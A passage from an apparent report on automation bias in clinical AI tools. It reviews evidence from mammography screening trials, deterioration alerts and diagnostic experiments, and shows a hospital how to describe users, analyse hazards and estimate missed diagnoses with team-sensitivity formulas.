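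These comparisons are good evidence that clinics did not get the benefit they paid for, but weak evidence about automation bias. Clinics that bought CAD may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Screening results also do not show where the software put its marks, so they cannot distinguish a cancer missed because the software marked nothing from one the radiologist would have missed anyway. The extra recalls look like commission errors, but radiologists might recall a woman out of legal caution even if they did not trust the mark.

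Some early studies of CAD measured only its potential benefit, by counting the cancers that the software marked but radiologists reading unaided had not acted on. This count predicts an actual benefit only if radiologists act on the correct marks and the software does not make their reading worse in other ways.

Neither condition held reliably. Radiologists who miss a cancer have often seen it and judged it harmless, and a mark that only shows where to look doesn't help with that judgement. Nearly all the marks were also false. At two marks per mammogram, a clinic screening 1,000 women would have seen about 2,000 marks, while perhaps five or six of the women had cancer. As with the sepsis alerts described earlier, radiologists could easily dismiss a correct mark along with the false ones. Medicare covered CAD from early on, so clinics probably had little reason to wait for better evidence.

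### The Swedish trial of modern AI

Newer software has done much better in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

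Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to the 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, then followed the women to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI against 73.8% without. The calculation was:

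sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. If the detection rate had stayed at 5.0 and only interval cancers had fallen, sensitivity would have been about 76%. The fall in interval cancers could also be due to chance (ratio between the groups 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval's upper limit did meet the trial's goal of showing that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

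Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have made the woman ill. But most of the extra ones were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper takes as a sign of real benefit.

MASAI is strong evidence that this way of running a screening programme works at least as well as the old one. It does not measure automation bias, because the AI changed both what the radiologists saw and how many of them read each mammogram. The interval cancer rate implies about 82 interval cancers in the AI group. Two radiologists working without AI might have caught some of these, but comparing the groups cannot show which. To find out, researchers would need the software's score and marks for each case, and a reading by someone who had not seen the software's output.

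New misses are most likely among cancers with a low score, because only one radiologist reads those mammograms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested version 1.7 of the software, which MASAI used, on past mammograms from Norway. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of interval cancers, some of which no reader could have seen at screening.

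Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists while they first read the mammograms, so those results could not make them overlook a cancer at that stage. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a mammogram to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement worked better than conventional reading.

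### Deterioration alerts in 11 hospitals

In July 2026, the New Jersey hospital group RWJBarnabas Health (2026) announced the results of a study of the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 of its hospitals. The index recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically alerts a rapid response team, which brings critical care staff to the ward, when a patient enters the highest-risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

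The unadjusted percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.76, so part of the apparent improvement came from differences between the patients treated before and after. Adjustment cannot remove the effect of everything else that changed in the hospitals over the same period, including staff training and a new way of responding to alerts. The researchers credit the combination of the index, the training and the new response. The index is one of the less accurate early-warning scores, behind even one that nurses can calculate by hand. A team can apparently perform well without the most accurate score if the alert brings the right people to the bedside.

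This use of AI also limits the harm from commission errors. A false alert sends a team to examine the patient, and the team can see that the patient is well. The share of high-risk patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The published results cover high-risk patients, so they do not show what happened to patients who deteriorated while their scores stayed low. If nurses made omission errors by watching those patients less closely because no alert had come, the study would not have measured any resulting harm.

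*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* studied the same index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. It found that alerts, combined with an agreed response by nurses and doctors, reduced escalations of care by 10.4 percentage points. An escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest. This result does not measure the same benefit as the New Jersey one, because this study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while the New Jersey hospitals used more calls to prevent deaths.

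That cohort study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients should be nearly alike except for the alert, so the design gives better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison. But the patients below the threshold were in the same units, cared for by staff who knew the system would warn them about others. If staff watched patients less closely when no alert came, those patients would have done worse than in a hospital without the tool, and the alerts would look more beneficial than they were.

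### What incident reports leave out

Hospitals and manufacturers report device problems to the FDA, but its database may miss harm from automation bias. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. A program that crashes or shows the wrong patient's score clearly qualifies. But an AI tool that fails to mark a cancer may be working as specified, since no tool finds every cancer, and the clinic may see no malfunction to report.

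The rules also cover errors by users, but somebody has to recognise the error first. Clinicians may not know that the software influenced them. In the study described earlier, they denied that misleading advice had affected their decisions. An interval cancer may also come to light up to two years after the screening, when a reviewer finds a cancer on the old mammogram and a radiologist's signature on the report. The reviewer cannot connect the miss to the software unless the clinic kept the software's output. Even a complete set of reports would not give a rate of harm, because nobody reports how many times clinicians used the tool safely.

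Safety investigators can learn more, because they can interview staff and reconstruct what was on the screen. But they examine few cases and may not ask about the software unless someone already suspects it. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, publishes annual lists of health technology hazards. Its experts rank them by judgement, so a high ranking for AI is a reason for concern but does not measure how many patients it has harmed.

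To attribute one patient's injury to automation bias, an investigator needs to know what the software showed and when the clinician saw it, and needs some evidence of what the clinician would have decided without it. Experiments can provide that evidence by recording the clinician's answer before showing the advice, as Küper and colleagues did with dermatologists, but hospital records rarely include such an answer.

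Serious misses can therefore go unnoticed even in a programme that is improving overall. Suppose a screening service adopts AI and, among 10,000 women, finds 16 cancers it would previously have missed but misses two it would previously have found. Its records show 14 more cancers detected, the same gain as in MASAI. The two cancers missed because of the tool look like ordinary interval cancers, and nobody files a report.

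## Describing the users and their working conditions

Hospital records rarely show whether software contributed to a missed diagnosis, so a hospital has to work out in advance whom a tool might mislead, and when. This starts with writing down who will use the tool, for which decision, where, and under what pressure. Staff can't list the errors users might make until they know who the users are, and a test with the wrong participants reveals little about the department that will use the tool.

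### Why "for use by clinicians" is too vague

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 doctors who work in Turkish emergency departments. About half were general practitioners, and the rest were residents (doctors in specialist training) or specialists in emergency medicine. Each looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung that can make it collapse). Before seeing any AI output, specialists identified 63% of the subtle cases and general practitioners 50%, a difference readers would miss if a report called both groups "clinicians" or "emergency doctors".

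The decision should be described as carefully as the user. The researchers expected AI to reduce the number of CT scans that doctors wanted, but the share of answers in favour of a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7% once doctors saw the output. Even so, 80.5% of the doctors thought that such a tool could reduce unnecessary scans. If a department buys this software to cut scanning, the dangerous error is to cancel a needed scan because the software marked nothing. Another department might buy it to catch missed cases, where a false mark could expose a healthy patient to radiation.

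A hospital should describe a tool's intended users more narrowly than the manufacturer's labelling does, because only the hospital knows its rota. Suppose a hospital tests a tool with its specialists on weekday afternoons and approves it "for use by clinicians". Six months later, a temporary doctor working alone at 3 a.m. sends a patient home because the tool marked nothing on the image. The doctor has broken no rule, but the hospital never tested the tool under conditions like these.

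### Workload and time pressure

The pathology experiment mentioned earlier, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 experts. Nearly all were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation.

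The experts judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged them again with predictions from a working AI model. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

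The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level required for direct DNA sequencing. They counted automation bias when an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in agreement with the AI. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or 7%. In another 29, the expert switched from a wrong answer to a correct one in agreement with the AI. AI reduced the average error, but experts who crossed the 25% line to agree with it were wrong more often than right.

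The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong at first. If experts had started with a correct answer and then seen wrong advice in a quarter of the 560 cases, they would have switched to a wrong answer in 27% of those. The 7% is therefore hard to compare with the 14% for Küper's dermatologists, which covers only cases where wrong advice followed a correct answer. On the other hand, nobody judged the images twice without AI, so some experts might have crossed the line on a second look anyway, especially when their first estimate was close to it.

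Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. The bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Time pressure may have made the errors larger, since the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But each average rests on 19 widely scattered estimates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

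There is firmer evidence that hurried experts leaned more on the AI. The researchers measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice, on a scale from 0 (keeping the first estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's):

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Even partial reliance can produce a wrong decision. If an expert would have said 20% but sees a prediction of 40% and settles halfway between the two, the resulting estimate of 30% is on the other side of the decision threshold.

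Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is a poor imitation of a busy department, because pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting rather than from a time limit on each one. In earlier research outside medicine, some experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. A user description should therefore record the particular pressures in enough detail to reproduce them in a test, such as how many patients are waiting, how often people interrupt the doctor and how late in the shift most of the work arrives.

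### Confidence in a first judgement

Rosbach and colleagues also asked the experts to rate their confidence on a five-point scale. Reliance on the AI was 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, a small effect of borderline statistical significance. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the AI-assisted estimate. Experts may have relied more on the AI because they felt reassured, or felt reassured because they had just agreed with it, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

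In the Turkish survey, doctors expressed no doubt in nearly two-thirds of their failures to identify a subtle pneumothorax. They could answer that one was present, that none was, or that they were not sure and would order a CT scan. They gave 339 answers of "no" and 183 of "not sure". This gives hospitals little reason to expect that doctors will know when they are unsure and ask for help. A description that relies on doctors to "seek advice if uncertain" does not cover the cases where they wrongly answered "no".

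### Seniority and task experience

In the pathology experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 with each higher band of experience, for a total drop of 0.18 across the four bands, from experts with less than five years to those with more than 15. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band. The measure also combines reliance on good and bad advice, so less reliance could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness.

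In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays and, in some countries, also interpret them. Each participant checked three of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm or hand for abnormalities. They first answered without AI help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI performed poorly, with a reported score of 12 correct out of 21.

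| Participants | Accuracy before and after correct AI | Accuracy before and after wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% to 57.3% | 59.0% to 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% to 65.2% | 68.6% to 64.3% |
| All | 49.2% to 62.6% | 62.3% to 57.5% |

When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall, with a fall of 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind, in 32.7% of responses compared with 19.3% for radiographers.

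The difference between students and radiographers is less certain than it looks. The researchers averaged percentages across examinations, but pooling the individual decisions gives falls of about six points for students and four for radiographers. Participants also gave their first answers about one image at a time and their last about the whole examination, so some of the change may come from having seen every view. The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. In addition, 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which no hospital would accept for reading X-rays.

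*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported a larger contrast. Their software underlines descriptions of autism-related behaviour in a child's notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with the software, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. With the software, they made the correct decision 62.5% of the time when it was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

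The effect of wrong advice depended on whether participants had finished their medical training, and this interaction was statistically significant. With wrong advice, those still in training got none of four decisions right (0%), while those who had finished got four of six right (66.7%). With correct advice, trainees got 68.8% right and those who had finished got 56.3%. The wrong-advice figures are based on so few decisions that one more correct answer from a trainee would have raised 0% to 25%.

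Six of those ten decisions also concerned one child, whose notes still said that the child had autism, in a sentence the researchers had meant to remove. The software suggested no autism, and four of the six clinicians who used it reached the wrong decision. So did three of the six who read the same notes without the software, which suggests that people were skimming long records with or without it. Participants felt about as sure when the software was wrong as when it was right, so their confidence was not a useful warning of error.

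### The difficulty with junior staff

Inexperienced readers have the most to gain from good advice, because they miss more on their own, and probably the most to lose from bad advice. The evidence for larger losses is stronger than the evidence for larger gains. Students lost more from bad advice than radiographers did, trainees lost more than trained clinicians, and in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the least experienced readers coped worst with wrong grades. Cırıl and colleagues cite a Taiwanese study of pneumothorax detection in which AI helped the most junior readers most. But qualified radiographers gained slightly more from correct AI than students did, and Strong and colleagues only hypothesize that less experienced clinicians gain more.

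The overall effect on a group depends on how often the tool is right:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

Based on the radiography figures, students perform better with the AI than without it if it is right more than about 42% of the time. For qualified radiographers, the threshold is about 23%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people responded in the same way, students would gain about 12 points and radiographers about 14. An accurate tool can therefore improve the average performance of the people most prone to automation bias.

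This does not settle who should have the tool, because the formula weights every error equally. Restricting it to specialists would protect junior doctors from its mistakes, but it would also withhold help from general practitioners who, in the Turkish survey, failed to identify half of the subtle pneumothoraces. A senior doctor who looks at the film before the patient leaves can catch a wrong suggestion that the junior doctor accepted, but nobody can if the patient goes home on the junior doctor's word alone. The user description should therefore say who sees the case next, and when.

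### Whether experience is a sufficient safeguard

Cırıl and colleagues conclude from their survey that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard", citing specialists' preference for a CT scan in subtle cases, which rose from 12.5% to 55.1% after they saw the AI's mark. The conclusion is probably right, but this result does not establish it.

Every AI output in the survey was correct, so the specialists never had a wrong one to reject. The questionnaire also caused part of the rise in CT requests. At first, doctors could request a scan only by answering "not sure", so specialists who confidently diagnosed a pneumothorax were recorded as not wanting one, and choosing a scan later counted as a change. About 30% of all pairs of answers were logically inconsistent, and excluding them reduces the overall rise in CT requests from 18.6 percentage points to 5.1.

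The researchers also report that AI raised the share of subtle pneumothoraces "captured" from 54.8% to 85.0%, by about 30 points at every level of seniority. A case counted as captured if the doctor had diagnosed it at the start or wanted a scan at the end. This measure could not fall, because a doctor who began with the correct diagnosis kept the credit whatever they did next. However, specialists in the survey failed to identify 37% of the subtle cases when working alone, so they too need help and will have reason to rely on a tool that offers it.

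Experiments with wrong advice provide better evidence on the question. Even the most experienced mammography readers did much worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and the mostly senior pathologists in Rosbach's study sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Experience appears to reduce reliance on wrong advice, but not enough to be the only protection. It can also lead people to dismiss good advice, as the dermatologists in Küper's study often did.

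Years in practice are a rough guide to skill at a particular task. In the Turkish survey, doctors with four to ten years' experience identified 85.0% of all pneumothoraces unaided, while those with more than ten years identified 78.5%. A description should record each user group's grade and how many such images the group reads in a month, because a specialist who has moved mostly into management may be a novice at this task.

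### Training and earlier experience of the tool

Strong and colleagues found that 35 of their 140 studies identified training or a proper introduction to the tool as important for using it well. Studies that taught people about the tool, its explanations and its uncertainty reported more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. But general AI training did not prevent automation bias in Qazi's trial, so a certificate of "AI training" is weak evidence of how someone will handle this tool's mistakes. The description should state what training each group has had on the specific product and who will not receive it. Temporary staff and doctors who rotate between hospitals are likely to miss it.

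People also bring expectations from their own use of AI. Radiographers and students in Rainey's study rated their trust in AI at about 4 out of 5 at the start and about 3.3 at the end, after only three examinations with a tool that was often wrong. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after users saw errors, even though the tool was performing within its expected range. A long run of correct results may increase trust. None of these experiments compared new users with people who had worked with the same tool for a year, so there is little evidence on the effect of experience. A hospital should at least find out what its staff have used before, because someone who learned to ignore the constant marks of an older product may ignore the new one as well.

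### How easily the user can check the output

Users can verify some AI outputs faster than others. Pathologists could check a predicted tumour percentage accurately by counting cells, but this takes too long for routine work, so they compare one estimate with another. A box drawn on a chest X-ray is quicker to check, and a CT scan can confirm or rule out the finding, but checking an unmarked X-ray requires reading the whole film.

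An explanation shown with an AI output may not make the output easier to check. In Rainey's study, the heatmap should have let participants see whether the AI was focusing on the right area. But for examinations with a real abnormality, average accuracy fell from 62.7% before the AI feedback to 58.5% after the heatmap, and rose to 70.3% only after participants saw the AI's diagnosis. The description should therefore include what a user can actually do to verify an output on that shift and how long it takes.

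### An example: a chest X-ray aid at night

Suppose a hospital wants its emergency doctors to use software like the product in the Turkish survey. That product analyses each X-ray when it reaches the hospital's image archive, looks for eight kinds of abnormality, draws a box around anything suspicious and gives a score from 1 to 100. The hospital and its staffing figures below are invented, but a real department would take the figures from its rota and records.

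| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Two emergency medicine residents, who read most of the films, and one emergency specialist. |
| Task experience | Each resident reads about 40 chest X-rays a month. The specialist reads about 15. |
| Decision | Whether an adult with chest pain or breathlessness may have a pneumothorax and needs treatment, a CT scan or a senior opinion. |
| Place and time | A shared workstation in the emergency department, from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
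| Pressure | About 25 chest X-rays a night, up to 12 patients waiting for each doctor, and an interruption every few minutes. Most films arrive after midnight, when the residents are already tired. |
| Who sees the case next | The specialist, if a resident asks. A radiologist reports the X-ray after 8 a.m., when some patients have already gone home. |
| Ways to check | Enlarge the film without the box, compare it with an earlier one, ask the specialist or order a CT scan. |
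| Training and earlier use | Residents complete a one-hour session with examples of this product's mistakes. None has used it before. |
| Excluded users | Temporary doctors and doctors from other departments who have not completed the session, medical students, and triage nurses. |
| Excluded patients and films | Children, and films taken with a portable machine or with the patient lying down. |
| Excluded uses | Sending a patient home or cancelling a planned CT scan because the software marked nothing. Ruling out any condition that the software does not look for. |

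The last exclusion matters because a result with no findings can look like evidence that the patient is healthy. Cırıl and colleagues cite a study of emergency chest X-rays in which findings outside one commercial tool's range were common, including abnormalities in the central part of the chest, at about 16%. Portable films are on the list because the survey used only upright X-rays from fixed equipment, so it offers no evidence about the films that the sickest patients tend to have.

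Several entries are hopes about how people will behave. The hospital should list these separately, with the reason for doubting each one, so that somebody has to test them.

| Assumption to test | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Doctors read the film before they look at the output. | Both appear on the same screen. |
| Doctors treat an unmarked film as one they still have to read. | Some readers of mammograms seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance. |
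| The software finds small pneumothoraces on this hospital's films. | In a comparison of four commercial tools that Cırıl and colleagues cite, sensitivity for small ones ranged from 9% to 86%. |
| Residents reject a wrong mark at 4 a.m. as readily as they would at noon. | The pathology experiment imitated time pressure with a countdown and did not test tiredness. |
| The specialist can look at a disputed film within 15 minutes. | The same specialist leads the resuscitation of critically ill patients. |
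| Excluded staff do not use the output, and nobody uses it for excluded films. | The software analyses every X-ray that arrives, and anyone who opens the film can see the result. |
| The morning report catches a missed pneumothorax in time. | The patient may have left hours earlier, and a pneumothorax can worsen quickly. |

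## Analysing the hazards and estimating the harm

If the residents in the chest X-ray example read unmarked films less carefully than the hospital assumes, a patient with a pneumothorax may go home untreated. In a risk analysis, the hospital traces each doubtful assumption to the harm it could cause, rates the risk and lists what it will do about it. Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Hospitals use similar methods when they install a tool.

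"Automation bias" is a poor entry in a hazard analysis because it is a tendency, and the severity of a tendency can't be rated. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people to it. (The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026, but the core process stayed the same, according to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance*.) For the chest X-ray aid, the hazard might be an undetected pneumothorax, and the hazardous situation a patient leaving the hospital with one. Over-reliance on the aid is then one of several causes, along with tiredness and poor films. The hospital can count these missed cases and look for ways to reduce them.

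Hospital software teams often struggle to analyse hazards and estimate harm. In *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, a thesis on health IT in the NHS, White (2019) thought the field did not understand the concept of a hazard well.

### Tasks and the errors users could make

A use-related risk analysis lists the tasks users perform with a device, the errors they could make in each task and the harm that could follow. Analysts first split the work into small steps. The FDA's example divides the use of a blood glucose meter into seven, from inserting the test strip to deciding what to do about the result. An observer could see someone insert the strip wrongly. With diagnostic AI, nearly every step consists of looking, interpreting or deciding, so an observer may not be able to tell whether a doctor is reading carefully or just glancing.

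Analysts can work in two directions. Failure mode and effects analysis begins with what a user might do wrong and follows it forward to the harm, while fault tree analysis begins with the hazard and works back to its causes. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA staff members, showed the table the agency recommends for the results. It also has columns for severity, for the control on each error and for the method of testing that control. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. Part of the table for the chest X-ray aid might look like this:

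| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation | Potential harm | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an unmarked film in full | Takes the absence of marks as reassurance and only glances at the film | A patient goes home with a pneumothorax | The lung collapses further, which can be fatal | Yes |
| Search the rest of a marked film | Stops at the marked area | A second abnormality goes unnoticed | Late treatment of a serious illness | Yes |
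| Judge whether a mark is right | Accepts a false mark | A healthy patient has a chest drain | Bleeding or infection | Yes |
| Judge whether a mark is right | Dismisses a correct mark | A pneumothorax goes untreated | The lung collapses further, which can be fatal | Yes |
| Check that the tool covers this kind of film | Relies on the output for a portable film | A very sick patient has the wrong diagnosis | Wrong or late treatment | Yes |

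Every task here is critical, so the last column does not help the hospital decide which error to address first. The recommended table also has no column for probability. The FDA considers the probability of use errors very difficult to determine, and severity a more meaningful guide to what needs fixing. That is sensible for an infusion pump with a few dangerous steps among many harmless ones, but a hospital ranking the errors above also needs a rough estimate of how often each will happen.

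The FDA does not count an event as a use error if device failure alone caused it. When the software misses a pneumothorax and the doctor misses it too, the doctor has made a use error only if the manufacturer expected an independent reading. If the doctor had no way to check the output in the time available, the failure is the device's, and more training will not prevent it.

A team analysing hazards around a table will overlook some errors. The FDA notes that use errors often surprise analysts and recommends watching people use the device in simulations. Fiala and Maiorana describe the analysis as a living document that the manufacturer updates as it discovers new risks. Other methods cover more than individual tasks. One of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, examines responsibilities and feedback. *System Safety for Health Information* (2025) applied it to decision support at the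 US Department of Veterans Affairs and found problems including missing feedback and clinical rules that nobody was responsible for. In the chest X-ray example, a resident could learn from the radiologist's morning report which films they had misread overnight, but only if somebody sends them the report.

### Risks that develop over months

Some risks are not specific to any single task. Mathias and colleagues identify seven human-factors risks in a practical guide published in *NEJM AI* and summarised in TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026). The examples on the right apply these risks to the chest X-ray aid.

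| Risk | How it could arise |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | A resident reads a score of 30 as a 30% chance of disease, although the manufacturer did not design it as a probability. |
| Miscalibrated trust | After several false marks, a doctor starts to ignore correct ones. |
| Automation bias | A doctor accepts an unmarked film as normal without reading it in full. |
| Deskilling | Residents who have always had the tool become worse at reading films without it. |
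| Technostress (strain caused by technology) | Staff tired of extra alerts and log-ins stop opening the full image. |
| Indication creep (use beyond the original purpose) | Doctors begin to rely on the tool for portable films or to rule out other conditions. |
| Errors after system changes or between operating modes | An update marks fewer films, and doctors take the drop as a sign of healthier patients. |

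Automation bias overlaps with miscalibrated trust, so a team that logs both should not count the same missed patient twice. Deskilling may cause no harm while the software works, but it makes doctors less able to catch its mistakes and to manage when it is down. Mathias and colleagues drew on standards, regulatory guidance, research papers and discussions with experts, and they still plan to test their recommendations on real devices. Their list of hazards is useful for finding any that a team has missed, but it does not show how common each one is.

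### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts draw barriers on the left that should prevent the event and barriers on the right that should limit the harm if it happens.

*Exploring the risks of automation bias in healthcare artificial intelligence applications* (Abdelwanis, Alarafati and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to examine the causes and consequences of automation bias in AI decision support. It proposes preventive measures for the design phase and mitigation strategies for use after deployment, but leaves measuring their effectiveness to future research. A hospital can therefore use such a diagram to identify possible barriers, but still has to find out how well they work.

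For a single department, it helps to put a countable event in the middle. In the chest X-ray example, this could be "a doctor accepts an unmarked film as normal when it shows a pneumothorax".

| Cause (left side) | Barrier before the event |
|---|---|
| The software misses small pneumothoraces on this hospital's films. | The hospital tests it on its own films before use. |
| The doctor takes the absence of marks as reassurance. | The doctor records a reading before seeing the output. |
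| Twelve patients are waiting. | A second doctor joins when the queue reaches a set length. |

| Barrier after the event | Consequence if it fails (right side) |
|---|---|
| The specialist looks at the film before the patient leaves. | The patient goes home with an untreated pneumothorax. |
| A radiologist reports the film after 8 a.m. and the hospital calls the patient back. | The lung collapses further at home. |
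| The patient has written advice on when to return. | The patient gets help too late. |

The specialist and the radiologist can both see that the software marked nothing, so their checks are only partly independent, like the later checks in the electrocardiogram example. A team can show this by labelling every barrier that depends on someone who has seen the software's output.

### Why "the clinician will check" is a weak control

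ISO 14971 puts risk controls in order of preference. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* explains that a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur. If that is not possible, the manufacturer should add protective measures such as barriers and alarms. If those do not reduce the risk enough, it should give users information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training.

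An instruction to check the AI's output belongs in the last group. The FDA prefers changes to the design because users have to remember instructions or look them up, the instructions may not be at hand when needed, and what users learn in training fades.

Automation bias can also make checking less reliable, because the doctor checks the tool's output with the same judgement that the tool may have swayed. If a hospital logs "the doctor relies too much on the tool" as a hazard and "the doctor reviews the output" as its control, the control depends on the judgement that the hazard puts in doubt. The hospital then records a lower risk rating without having changed anything in the department.

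The tool in the example should not cover portable films, so the hospital could tell doctors to ignore its output for them or set the software not to display it. If the software recognises portable films correctly, hiding the output removes this cause of error, because doctors cannot rely on a result they do not see.

Clinicians' checks still offer some protection. The dermatologists in Küper's study usually kept a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. ISO 14971 allows controls that depend on users, but BSI notes that the manufacturer must verify that each control works and check that it creates no new risk. An AI aid is a control against missed findings, and automation bias is one of the new risks it creates. The risk analysis should therefore include an estimate of how often clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

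### Estimating how many patients the team will miss

Team sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom clinicians detect with the AI's output in view:

team sensitivity = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Here s is the AI's sensitivity, a is the clinicians' detection rate when the AI detects the disease, and b is their detection rate when it misses the disease. Testing the AI alone gives s, although s can drift after installation. Measuring a and b requires testing clinicians as they use the tool.

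The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a department takes 10,000 chest X-rays, about 13 months' worth at 25 a night, and 200 of them show a pneumothorax. Doctors working alone detect 80%, or 160. The AI has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. With a = 0.95, doctors accept 171 of the 180 correct flags.

| | Found among the 180 that the AI flags | Found among the 20 that it misses | Total found |
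|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors keep reading unmarked films as well as before (b = 0.80) | 171 | 16 | 187 |
| Doctors rely heavily on the absence of marks (b = 0.30) | 171 | 6 | 177 |

In the second row, ten patients miss their diagnosis because of over-reliance, yet the total is still 17 higher than without the tool. Even if the doctors found none of the 20, the total would be 171, which is still higher than without the tool, so comparing totals cannot reveal the problem.

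The doctors are unlikely to notice it either. The AI misses a pneumothorax in one film out of 500, so a resident who reads 40 films a month would see such a film about once a year and might never learn that the AI had missed something.

### When the tool does more harm than good

The tool breaks even when the team finds as many patients as doctors would without it. If u is the unaided detection rate:

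s·a + (1 − s)·b = u

s·(a − b) = u − b

s = (u − b) / (a − b)

With u = 0.80, a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, the break-even sensitivity is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77. At a sensitivity of 0.70, the tool would flag 140 of the 200 patients, and doctors would find 133 of them. They would find only 18 of the 60 it missed, for a total of 151, nine fewer than without the tool. If b were 0.80, the same as u, the break-even sensitivity would be zero, because doctors would find the patients the tool missed as often as they would without it.

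Hospitals should repeat this calculation for the cases that matter most. A tool might have an overall sensitivity of 0.90 and still fall below the break-even point for small pneumothoraces, which commercial tools detect very unevenly. The values of u, a and b would also differ for these cases, so the 0.77 does not apply to them.

The estimated loss of ten patients is based on the assumption that doctors working alone would find the 20 cases the AI misses as easily as the other 180. But those cases may be harder for people too. Suppose unaided doctors would still find 160 cases in total, but only ten of the 20 and 150 of the rest. The loss from over-reliance would then be four patients instead of ten. An adjustment of this size is realistic, because in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers without the software found unmarked cancers only about half as often as correctly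 marked ones.

The break-even formula also treats a and b as fixed when s changes. But a less sensitive tool would miss some easy cases along with the hard ones, and doctors might catch more of the easy ones. They might also trust the tool less after seeing it fail. The total of 151 could therefore be too pessimistic.

The formula can also be too optimistic. Alberdi's results correspond to u = 0.68, a = 0.81 and b = 0.39, which give a break-even sensitivity of about 0.69. But readers with the software did worse than unaided readers even on cancers it marked correctly, so a more sensitive version might not have closed the gap. The study did not randomise its readers, so this result is a reason for caution about the formula more than evidence about the software. The formula is most useful for testing how much the answer changes with different plausible values of b.

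### The same calculation for false alarms

Commission errors need a second calculation, which uses the patients without the disease:

team specificity = t·c + (1 − t)·d

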